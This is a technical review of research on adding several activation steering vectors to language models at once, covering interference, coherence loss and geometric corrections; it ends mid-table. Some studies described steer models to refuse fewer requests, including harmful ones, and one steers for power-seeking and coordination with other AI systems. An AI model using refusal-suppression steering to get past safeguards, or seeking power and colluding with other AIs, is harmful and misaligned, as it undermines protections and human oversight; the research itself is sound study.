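Kang and colleagues argue that simply adding steering vectors had looked unreliable because earlier studies chose layers and strengths poorly. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. They steered the models to answer English prompts in one of nine other languages, to be concise, and to refuse fewer requests. For each attribute, they tried four layers and five strengths, using vectors of length 1.

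Steering for language worked best at the earliest layer tested, and steering for the other two attributes generally worked best at the next one tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen settings were layer 6 with strength 4 for the language vector and layer 14 with strength 6 for the conciseness vector. The combinations used each vector's individual settings without further tuning.

Of the pairs, language with conciseness is the most like an ordinary product requirement, and here steering generally scored below a plain instruction such as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." Results also varied more between languages than for language with reduced refusal. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B best. The standard for success can be low. Asked how vaccination protects individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama-3.1-8B answered in one line of faulty German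 that vaccines protect against infection. The researchers list this reply as a success, although it left out herd immunity.

The scoring makes both failures and successes hard to interpret. Conciseness is the fraction by which steering shortens the reply in tokens, so a reply half as long as the unsteered one scores 0.5. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so an equally brief answer can score lower. The final score is the harmonic mean of average language success, average conciseness and average relevance. Suppose all the replies were relevant, but half were in German at full length and half were in English and extremely short. The averages would be about 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the final score would be about 0.6, although no reply was both German and short.

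On average, combining the language vector with the one that reduces refusals gave better results than prompting in all four models. So did combining all three vectors, although the results varied more between languages. But this comparison is distorted because the prompted models often refused, and a refusal counts as a failure. Steering could therefore score higher even if the vectors combine poorly. Comparing the pair with the language vector alone is more informative. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, although the pair's score and the language vector's score combine different measures.

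Refusals are also short, which would have skewed the length comparison in the three-way test, so the researchers measured conciseness in all four models against steered replies from Llama-3.1-8B. The test mixes merged and separate injection, because the conciseness and refusal vectors share a layer, where they are scaled and summed. In Llama-3.1-8B both have strength 6, and since they are nearly orthogonal, their sum has a length of about 8.5.

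### Thirty-six writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result with a broader set of attributes. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, including rhyme, sarcasm, emojis, a formal tone and the style of a screenplay, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each one they chose layer 16 or 20, and the strength that expressed the style most within their coherence floor of 75. They then compared four ways of combining vectors:

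- *Orthogonalised*: remove from the second vector the part that points along the first, then sum them at their tuned strengths.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own tuned layer and strength.
- *Tuned mean*: average the vectors after multiplying them by their tuned strengths.
- *Unit norm*: average the vectors after rescaling them to length 1, then multiply by one fixed strength, at layer 16 or at layer 20.

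With two styles at once, on the kind of short questions they had used for tuning, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
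| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The same styles had scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama when steered one at a time, so every method lost at least 15 points of style. Most of the differences in style between methods mean little because the scores have standard errors of 3 to 5 points. The coherence scores differ far more. The three methods that reuse the tuned strengths all fell below 75, the minimum that each vector had met alone, while the unit-norm methods stayed above it.

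Some of the pairs in the first three rows received identical treatment, because orthogonalising and averaging apply only if both vectors have the same tuned layer. If they don't, both methods add each vector at its own layer, at full strength. When two vectors share a tuned layer, the different-layers method moves one of them down by a single layer.

The unit-norm methods probably stay coherent largely because they steer more weakly. Their fixed strength is twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, and it is divided among the styles. With two styles, each vector is added at about the average original length, equivalent to a strength of 1. With four, each gets the equivalent of 0.5. By comparison, the search for individual strengths started with whole numbers from 1 to 5. The combined vector also gets shorter as styles are added. If the steering vectors are orthogonal,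 its length is 1.4 times their average length with two styles and 1.0 times with four.

The results for larger combinations fit this calculation. The researchers tested up to four styles on PLUME's summaries and emails, using its scale from −2 to +2. Adding styles raised coherence under the unit-norm methods but made the other methods' output incoherent. Style expression fell under every method, and with four styles most methods averaged zero or less. Unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance in Qwen, while the tuned mean did in Llama. Many single vectors were also weaker on summaries and emails than on short questions, so combining vectors explains only part of the loss.

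### Why the results disagree

The choice of model does not explain the difference, since both Kang et al. and Subbiah et al. used Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining possible explanations are the attributes, the steering layers and strengths, and the output length.

How well steering vectors combine clearly depends on the attributes. When Kang's team changed only the second attribute, from reduced refusal to conciseness, the combination went from mostly outperforming the prompt to mostly underperforming it, though the refusals exaggerate that difference. Output language may also be unusually easy to combine with other attributes, because it barely constrains content or tone, and once a reply has begun in German, the existing text makes more German likely. Two writing styles can conflict because both affect word choice. A rhyming screenplay is hard to write even without steering, and screenplay and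 rhyme were both among the styles that Subbiah's team found hardest to steer individually.

Plain addition can still work poorly when one of the attributes is easy to steer. In the largest of these tests, Gurgurov and colleagues combined each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality, truthfulness and step-by-step reasoning, in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The score was again a harmonic mean. Single vectors averaged 74.8, but pairs averaged 49.6. Instructions in the prompt averaged 72.4 on the same pairs, even though some of the behaviours were harmful ones that models tend to refuse. Pairs with English averaged 70.6, compared with 32.7 for Russian and 26.5 for Arabic.

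This result suggests that placement and strength matter too. Gurgurov's team added both vectors at every layer, using strengths chosen for each vector alone. In the Llama models, those strengths ranged from 0.25 to 1 per layer. Kang's team used strengths of 4 to 6, but at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector at each of 32 layers can have a much larger total effect than adding it at one, and a second vector means another 32 additions.

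Using separate layers doesn't guarantee success, however. Subbiah's team did so and got coherence scores of 40.5 and 47.7. Their layers were close together, but that alone cannot explain the failure, because van der Weij's team had some success with adjacent layers. Another possible cause is how Subbiah's team tuned the vectors. They chose the strongest expression that kept coherence above 75, which tends to bring each vector close to the point where text breaks down, so adding a second can easily push the text past it. Kang's team chose strengths by a score that combined the attribute with relevance, which may have kept each vector further from that point.

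Output length differs even more between the studies. Van der Weij's team scored one-token answers. Kang's team stopped replies at 64 tokens (about 50 English words), or at 512 if conciseness was one of the attributes. Gurgurov's team allowed 256 tokens, and Subbiah's team asked for whole emails and summaries. A method can look dependable in a short test and fail in a long one, because errors build up as the reply gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that every token had a 0.5% risk of starting a breakdown. Then 73% of replies would still be intact after 64 tokens, but only 28% after 256 and 8% after 512.

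The most favourable results come from the shortest outputs. In Kang's study, the pair with the longer length limit also did worse. But that pair also had a different second attribute, and no study here varies length while holding attributes, layers and strengths fixed. The data therefore can't separate the three explanations. Anyone combining vectors should test them on the attributes and reply lengths that the product needs.

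### A coherence floor hides the cost

The result also depends heavily on whether researchers hold the vectors' strengths or the text quality constant when they add a vector. If they keep the strengths that worked individually, the combined change to the model's activations grows and the text becomes less coherent. If they lower the strengths until the text is acceptable again, each attribute weakens. The same tradeoff therefore appears as lost coherence in the first case and weak control in the second.

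Under the quadratic approximation, we can estimate how much weaker each control must be when several are combined. Suppose a coherence floor sets a fixed limit on the total loss of coherence, and each vector causes the same loss at a given strength, with no cross terms. Then n controls at strength α cause n times the loss of one. To stay within the limit, each strength has to fall by a factor of √n, so four controls can each have half the strength that one could have alone.

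Halving the steering strength can reduce an attribute's effect by much more than half, because the response to strength is S-shaped. In the earlier example, joyful words had a combined probability of 91% at strength 2 and 49% at strength 1. If four independent attributes behaved this way, each would succeed about half the time at half strength. All four would succeed together only about 6% of the time, and this problem would not appear in a coherence score.

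Ghasemi and colleagues provide a good example in the plain-addition baseline against which they compare their own method. They tested five tones and five personality traits, in every combination of one, two and three from the same set, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they searched for the largest strength that kept the replies coherent. A judge model rated each attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. Averaged over the three models and both sets of attributes, plain addition gave these results:

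| Attributes steered | Gain in attribute score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 86.5 |

Unsteered replies had a coherence of 92. About four fifths of the gain disappeared when the second and third attributes were added, a loss that the last column alone does not show. Some of this decline may come from the judge, which gave even unsteered replies higher scores when it rated several attributes at once, leaving less room for improvement. For the tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered average rose from 3.8 with one attribute to 5.2 with three.

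When the researchers skipped the search and fixed the strength at 1 for pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B, coherence fell to 28.5, compared with 83.9 at the strengths the search found. The stronger steering also produced an average trait score of 1.16, below the 1.72 of unsteered replies, presumably because incoherent text expresses no trait clearly.

Gurgurov's team combined vectors without lowering their strengths and measured the effect on knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant-strength vector, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. Guessing would score about 31%, so one vector removed about a fifth of the models' margin over guessing, and two removed about three quarters. The small further drop with a third vector is weak evidence that it was harmless, since little of that margin was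 left to lose.

A fair comparison of ways to combine vectors therefore has to measure both attribute expression and coherence at several strengths. One method is better than another if it expresses the attributes more strongly at the same coherence, or keeps more coherence at the same expression. The table from Subbiah's study has only one setting for each method, so it can't show whether the unit-norm average is a better method or was just applied more weakly. Testing this would require lowering the strengths of the other three methods until their coherence matched that of the unit-norm average, then comparing expression.

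Ghasemi's team also report a "joint success rate", but they calculate it by finding the share of requested attributes that improved in each reply and averaging over replies. Plain addition scored 29% on this measure for pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B. Both traits therefore improved in at most 29% of replies, and possibly in none.

Even if combining vectors caused no interference or loss of strength, they would all succeed together less often than each succeeds separately. If each control works independently in 80% of replies, four will all work in 41% of replies, as noted earlier, and ten in about 11%. For all four to work in 80% of replies, each would have to work in about 95%. Many vectors don't reach that rate even when used alone, at any strength that leaves the text readable.

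## Why controls interfere with one another

Two steering vectors can interfere because of their lengths, the angle between them, or what later layers do with their sum. They can also seem to interfere when the attributes they control are hard to separate even in unsteered text.

### Four kinds of interference

*Dominance* occurs when one vector is much longer than the other, as with some of the personality vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues measured in Llama-3.2-3B. They found a length ratio of 2.8 to 1 at one layer. At that ratio, the sum of two orthogonal vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter one.

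*Cancellation* occurs when the vectors point partly in opposite directions, as those for a concise and an expert tone do (cosine similarity −0.45).

*Overshoot* is the reverse, where vectors reinforce each other. In the same model, the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine similarity of 0.46 at layer 14. Adding both at length 1 moves the residual stream 1.46 along each direction, so a strength that was barely safe for one vector may be too high for the pair.

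*Joint processing* can make even orthogonal vectors interfere, because later layers receive only the combined stream. Transformers rescale the stream before each attention and feed-forward part. If the stream has length 10 and an engineer adds an orthogonal vector of length 5, that vector contributes 5/√125 ≈ 0.45 after rescaling to length 1. Adding a second vector of length 10, orthogonal to both, reduces the contribution to 5/√225 ≈ 0.33. Thresholds can also make one vector's effect depend on another. If a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the distances moved along two vectors, moving 1 along either alone gives 0, but moving 1 along both gives 0.5.

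*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) deals with a related problem. Engineers usually compute the second vector from unsteered activations, but during generation the first vector has already shifted the activations.

Making the vectors equally long does not reliably stop one from dominating. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two writing styles, one often dominated, and this seemed more pronounced with the methods that rescale every vector to length 1. Vectors of equal length can still differ in the strength of their effects, and rescaling discards the individually tuned strengths that had partly compensated for this difference.

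Zeng and colleagues measured how often steering two traits at once fails. They steered Qwen3-8B for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, adding both vectors at layer 20 with strength 2.5. They compared each trait's score, out of 100, with its best score when steered alone. A pair was constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points, dominant if one scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20, and destructive if both fell by more than 20. A trait was natural if the model already showed it without steering.

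| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait anchors the combination. But only three of the 19 traits were natural, so all 48 mixed pairs include one of the same three. Also, 2.5 was the highest strength they used, and they did not test random vectors of the same length. Some of the 40 destructive pairs may therefore have failed because the total push was too large, rather than because the two traits in the pair interfere with each other.

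### The argument for independent control

Plain addition makes sense if the following argument is sound:

1. Each attribute is a direction in the residual stream, and moving further along it produces more of the attribute.
2. The directions for different attributes are nearly orthogonal.
3. Later layers respond additively, so two vectors together change the output by the sum of their separate changes.
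4. Therefore, the effects of the controls add up, and each attribute ends up at the level its own control would produce alone.

If an attribute's level depends only on the distance along its direction in the model, a change at right angles to that direction does not affect the level. If the later layers are additive, this independence also holds in the output.

The first premise is the linear representation hypothesis, some versions of which also include the second premise. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues assume concepts which do not logically interfere can have orthogonal directions under a suitable "causal inner product". An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and it can give some dimensions more weight than others. Two vectors can be orthogonal under one rule but not under another, so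 an ordinary cosine similarity of zero does not establish independence in Park and colleagues' sense.

A model also has limited room for orthogonal directions, because a space with d dimensions holds at most d of them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* illustrates the problem with three independent concepts that have to share two dimensions. This limit matters little for a handful of controls, since two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL. The tone vectors' similarities of −0.45 and 0.46 are far too large to be chance, so the overlap comes from something in the model, the attributes or the examples rather than a lack of space.

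### One attribute can need several directions

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compares single steering vectors with conceptors, which are matrices that can act on several directions at once. In the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, conceptors had win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers, against 0.50 to 0.62 for single vectors. The gap was widest in layers where the attribute spanned several dimensions (3 to 10 for sentiment, 15 to 24 for political leaning). Where one direction captured most of the attribute, the two methods performed about equally well. The test used only 50 samples and the best settings for each layer, but it suggests that treating an attribute as a single direction can be a good approximation at one layer and a poor one at another.

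An apparently single attribute may also be two. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models as they answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore have little effect on its choices.

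Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors contain the features they are named after. He broke vectors for 950 concepts down into the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20. It was in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This counts against the first premise only if the autoencoder had found the model's real features, which is uncertain. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws the safer conclusion that a working steering vector can change behaviour but does not prove that the model represents the concept that way.

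### Orthogonal personality vectors still move other traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether orthogonality gives independent control. They made steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered for one trait at a time while the model answered interview-style personality questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored all five traits from 1 to 5. They measured a vector's effect on a trait as the trait's score with the vector added minus its score with the vector subtracted, so the effect can range from −4 to 4.

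The original vectors overlapped substantially. Bhandari and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the overlap, the strictest of which makes every pair of vectors exactly orthogonal while treating all five equally. These were the effects in LLaMA-3-8B after that correction, with one column for each steering vector:

| Effect on | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
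|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

If the controls were independent, every number off the diagonal would be close to zero, but 19 of the 20 are larger than 1 in absolute value. The openness vector changed extraversion slightly more than it changed openness. The correction made little difference, since the original openness vector changed openness by 3.1 and neuroticism by −3.5, its largest side effect. Ministral-8B showed similar links between traits, although its neuroticism vector barely affected neuroticism with or without the correction.

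Bhandari and colleagues steered for only one trait at a time, but we can estimate the effects of steering for two by assuming that the individual effects add. Suppose an engineer wants more openness and less extraversion, so she adds the openness vector and subtracts the extraversion vector at the same strength. The effect on extraversion would be 3.00 − 3.00 = 0, and the effect on openness would be 2.90 − 1.88 = 1.02, about a third of the openness vector's effect alone. She could solve two equations to find better strengths. An effect of +2 on openness and −2 on extraversion would require about 3.2 times the tested strength for the openness vector and −3.9 times for the extraversion vector. By the quadratic approximation, the capability loss from each vector alone would be at least ten times as large as at the tested strength, and the text would probably break down.

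The side effects may be smaller than they appear in the table. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness are all socially desirable, so a judge model may score a good answer higher on all four. Steering also lowered fluency, and garbled answers may score badly on every desirable trait. Neither effect can explain why the conscientiousness vector lowered extraversion. The scores also come from the models' descriptions of themselves, and the results of Kocielnik and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the models' behaviour would change in the same way.

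Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that orthogonal vectors damage fluency. Adding the orthogonal vector for openness gave a fluency score of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 5.0 for ordinary steering, and subtracting it gave 2.8, compared with 3.8. However, the scores for ordinary steering come from an earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may explain part of the drop.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports nearly orthogonal vectors across three model families, with an effective rank of 97–99%, which seems to contradict the finding that Big Five vectors overlap. Effective rank, given here as a share of its maximum, estimates how many separate directions a set of vectors covers. A high value doesn't rule out overlap, since by the usual definition five vectors still reach about 97% when every pair has a cosine similarity of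 0.3. The two studies agree on the more important point that removing the overlap hardly changed the model's behaviour.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion for refusal. They proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction also leaves the other unaffected in later layers.

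### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the first and third premises. He takes two claims from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. *Intensity as scaling* is the claim that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. *Composition as addition* is the claim that a model represents a combination of features, such as feedback in an informal style, by adding their vectors.

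Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing replies with negative sentiment. Each strength steered only for its own task, which is evidence against the view that a higher strength gives more of the same attribute.

A network can do this with ordinary components. Let x be the distance moved along a direction, and let a few neurons together compute

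max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The result is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to 0 at x = 3 and stays there. Other neurons could respond to a different range of x and trigger a different behaviour. Hewitt's finding doesn't depend on this mechanism, but the example shows why the same direction can cause different behaviours at different strengths.

Adding two steering vectors does not always combine their effects. One researcher found two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. This is an extreme form of joint processing, and testing each vector alone would not reveal it.

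One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because an optimiser searched for them and a difference of means would not produce them. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call difference-of-means vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. He adds that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and preserve more quality. He thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

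This is a good reply to someone who holds the linear representation hypothesis as a general law, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know how often ordinary vectors fail to behave as expected. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so an optimiser has plenty of freedom to find a direction that meets four conditions, and finding one doesn't show that such directions are common. Hewitt says that his constructions do not rule out that some directions are truly linear, but he rejects relying on linearity without testing it.

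*SYNC* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues trained steering vectors with a method called BiPO and found that adding them together could preserve several behaviours and even improve individual scores.

Hewitt also mentions the difficulty of steering for several attributes at once as a possible sign that the hypothesis fails, and cites the study by van der Weij's team as an example. This evidence is weaker because overlapping vectors or badly chosen strengths could also explain the difficulty.

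The effects of ordinary vectors can also fail to add up, though more mildly. Suppose a polite reply has a probability of 50%, and each of two controls adds 2 to its log-odds. One control raises the probability to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The log-odds add exactly, but the first control adds 38 percentage points to the probability and the second adds only 10. Whether effects are additive therefore depends on whether researchers measure logits, probabilities or a judge's scores.

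### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are *non-identifiable*, meaning that several different vectors for the same attribute fit all the observations equally well. If they are right, cosine similarity is less informative than it would be if each attribute had exactly one vector.

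For small shifts, a vector v changes the logits by about Jv, where J now covers all the steps from the steered layer to the logits. If the output ignores some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v then leaves its effect on the output unchanged. The proof covers only the linear approximation. J also differs between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on the output for one prompt may change it for another.

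A three-dimensional example shows how cosine similarity can mislead when combining controls. Suppose the output ignores the third coordinate, and take v₁ = (1, 0, 2). The vectors (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −2) all have the same effect on the output, but their cosine similarities with v₁ are 0.8, 0 and −0.8. An engineer could therefore make two controls look entangled or separate without changing what the model writes. Orthogonal vectors can also have identical effects, as (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) do. This may be one reason making the Big Five vectors orthogonal changed so little.

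The experiments support this only in part. Venkatesh and Kurapath made steering vectors for five attributes, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to each, then compared the texts produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 prompts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the original vectors. If an original vector had length 10, its cosine similarity with the altered vector was 0.995, and similar behaviour would be expected.

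A second test compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors pointing partly in opposite directions had almost the same effect. This could also happen if both vectors had very little effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering personality.

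In a third test, the original and altered vectors for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts, which is not negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the measure divides the difference by the standard deviation, so noise alone should make it smaller. Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, but how different they can be in practice remains unclear.

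### When the attributes themselves are linked

Some links between attributes come from the examples used to make a vector. If 80% of the warm replies agree with the user but only 30% of the cold ones do, the difference of means includes half of the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Adding the vector then makes the model more agreeable as well as warmer. An engineer can remove this link by choosing warm and cold replies that agree with the user equally often.

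Links between traits in the model's own training text are harder to remove. If warm writers there usually agree with their readers, the model learns to predict agreement after warm words. Even a warmth vector that didn't encode agreement would then increase it, because each warm sentence becomes part of the context for the next one. Ibrahim's team found that warmth training also increased sycophancy, which fits this explanation.

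*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) measures how much such links limit control. The experiment changed one concept in each sample while trying to keep the rest of the content fixed, and gradually made the concept more dependent on that content. The average squared error rose smoothly from 0.011 with no dependence to 0.206 at the strongest setting, still far below the error from making no change. A classifier that tested only for the new concept rated the steering as perfect throughout, so an attribute score can miss this kind of loss.

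Correlated training data do not fully explain the interference, however. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering with sparse autoencoder features changed the intended concept but also significantly affected others. The pattern looked similar when correlations between concepts in the training data rose as high as 0.9. If those correlations were the main cause, the side effects should have become clearly worse.

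Other attributes conflict in meaning. For example, a five-word answer cannot show ten steps of working. Big Five personality traits instead overlap, since a talkative and friendly answer is evidence of both extraversion and agreeableness. Changing the vectors cannot separate attributes that the judge identifies from the same words.

Prompting can help tell these causes apart. If a model produces both attributes when asked, the combination is possible, and a failure under steering comes from the method. In the large test by Gurgurov's team, instructions scored far higher than plain addition on the same pairs. The models could evidently produce most of those combinations, so conflicts in meaning cannot account for the gap.

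### What cosine similarity can predict

The lengths of two vectors and their cosine similarity exactly determine the length of their sum and how far that sum moves the residual stream along each vector. Extreme similarities therefore allow firm predictions. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of −1 cancel completely, so adding both has no effect on later layers. When the similarity is close to 1, the vectors push in nearly the same direction, and no practical choice of strengths can raise one attribute without the other.

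A similarity near zero is much less informative. It rules out cancellation and overshoot along the two vectors at that layer, but the controls can still interfere if the model processes them jointly, the attributes are linked, or the total push is too large. Kang's team linked near-orthogonality to successful combinations, but output language is also largely unrelated in meaning to conciseness or refusal, and that may matter more than the angle. Moderate similarities are hard to interpret too, because part of the overlap may lie in directions that don't affect the output.

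The cross term v₁ᵀFv₂ from the quadratic approximation avoids that last problem because F gives no weight to directions that leave the output unchanged. In the three-dimensional example, the cross term is therefore the same for all three versions of the second vector. But the approximation holds only for small shifts, and the cross term measures overlap between the vectors' effects on next-token probabilities, not their effects on warmth or sycophancy.

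Interference between two attributes has to be measured in the model's replies, under four conditions. Suppose a judge scores warmth at 3 out of 10 without steering, 6 with the warmth vector, 4 with a vector against sycophancy, and 5 with both. If the effects added up, the score with both would be 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so interference has lowered the score by 2 points. Checking every pair of ten attributes at one strength requires 56 conditions (the 45 pairs, the ten single vectors and the unsteered model).

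## Geometric methods for separating overlapping controls

In Llama 2 7B Chat, the steering vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine similarity of 0.87, according to Ogasawara and colleagues. Adding both at length 1 moves the residual stream 1.87 along each direction, nearly twice the intended distance. Adding one and subtracting the other moves it only 0.13 in each intended direction. Several geometric methods try to correct for such overlap without training, using only the vectors and the current activation.

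### Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation leaves the first vector as it is and removes from the second whatever points along the first. For vectors u₁ and u₂ of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the second becomes

u₂′ = u₂ − c·u₁

which has length √(1 − c²). At c = 0.87 that is 0.49, so the second vector keeps about half its length. A third vector would lose its parts along both earlier directions.

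The result depends on the order, which determines which vector stays whole. The method can also push an attribute in the wrong direction when one attribute should rise and the other fall. Adding u₁ moves the stream 0.87 along u₂, and subtracting u₂′ moves it back by only 0.24, so the stream ends up 0.63 further towards the attribute that should fall. Rescaling u₂′ to length 1 reduces this shift to 0.38, but it is still in the wrong direction.

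The strictest correction that Bhandari's team tried on the Big Five vectors turns all of them equally, so the result doesn't depend on their order. For this pair, each vector would turn by about 30 degrees and keep a cosine similarity of 0.86 with its original.

### Pushing and setting

Plain addition pushes every activation the same distance, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and colleagues propose setting the activation instead, by moving it to a chosen position t along the vector's direction:

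x′ = x + (t − uᵀx)u

With a target of 1 along u, an activation at 0.2 moves by 0.8, one at 0.9 moves by 0.1, and one at 1.4 moves back by 0.4. Repeating the operation changes nothing. The drawback is that every steered token ends up at the same position, which erases any information the model encoded in differences along u.

With two overlapping vectors, setting the second position disturbs the first. An engineer can avoid this by solving for both amounts at once. For a target of 1 on each direction, starting from 0, the amounts a and b must satisfy

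a + 0.87b = 1 and 0.87a + b = 1

so a = b = 1/1.87 ≈ 0.53.

| Procedure | Amount of u₁ | Amount of u₂ | Position along u₁ | Position along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push both | 1 | 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Set u₁, then u₂ | 1 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Solve for both | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |

Opposite targets are much harder to reach. If the targets are 1 on u₁ and −1 on u₂, setting u₁ first and then u₂ leaves the activation at −0.63 along u₁, on the wrong side of zero. Solving for both together reaches the targets by adding 7.7 units of u₁ and −7.7 units of u₂. These mostly cancel, but the remaining shift has length 3.9, compared with 1.03 when both targets are 1. Under the quadratic approximation, the capability loss would be about 14 times as large if the output were equally sensitive in every direction.

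### Changing the coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues first give each vector a strength scale of its own. They sweep the strength, record the attribute score f, and look for the interval from A to B that contains zero and minimises

(|lowest score − f(A)| + |highest score − f(B)|) / 2 + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A)) / (B − A))

The first part favours endpoints near the bottom and top of the curve, and the second part, with γ = 0.1, favours a steep rise between them. For power-seeking, the curve flattened below −0.6 and peaked around 0.5, so those two strengths are rescaled to −1 and +1. Panickssery's team had instead scaled all their vectors to a common length, which makes the strength applied for one attribute depend on which others are in the set.

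The method then handles k attributes together in four steps:

1. Put the k steering vectors, scaled to length 1, into the columns of a matrix U.
2. Split the activation into x = r + Uz. Here r is at right angles to all the vectors, and z lists how much of each vector the rest contains.
3. Shift and rescale each coordinate of z so that the mean of the examples with the attribute is at +1 and the mean of those without it is at −1.
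4. Replace the coordinates with the wanted values, undo the rescaling to get z′, and return x′ = r + Uz′.

Setting one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, so the order in which they are set no longer matters. The extra computation is small because nearly all of it is multiplying the activation by k vectors.

The change of coordinates matters only if step 4 replaces coordinate j. If step 4 adds δ to the coordinate instead, the activation changes by Uz′ − Uz = δuⱼ, which is the same as plain addition. Replacing the coordinate differs from plain addition because the amount added depends on how much of uⱼ the activation already contains.

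The method also does not solve the pair of equations above. Those equations fix the activation's positions along u₁ and u₂, while the coordinates in z are the amounts of each vector. Raising the first coordinate by 1 leaves the second unchanged but still moves the activation 0.87 along u₂. An experiment is needed to determine whether this separates the attributes, because that depends on which quantity the later layers respond to.

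Ogasawara and colleagues tested five pairs with similarities from 0.62 to 0.87 in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used two-option questions scored by logit difference. *Sensitivity* is the standard deviation of one attribute's score as the other control's strength varies from −2 to 2, so lower is better. *Range* is the difference between an attribute's highest and lowest scores as its own strength varies from −1 to 1, so higher is better.

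| Method | Sensitivity, steered first | Sensitivity, steered second | Range, other control at −1 | Range, other control at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
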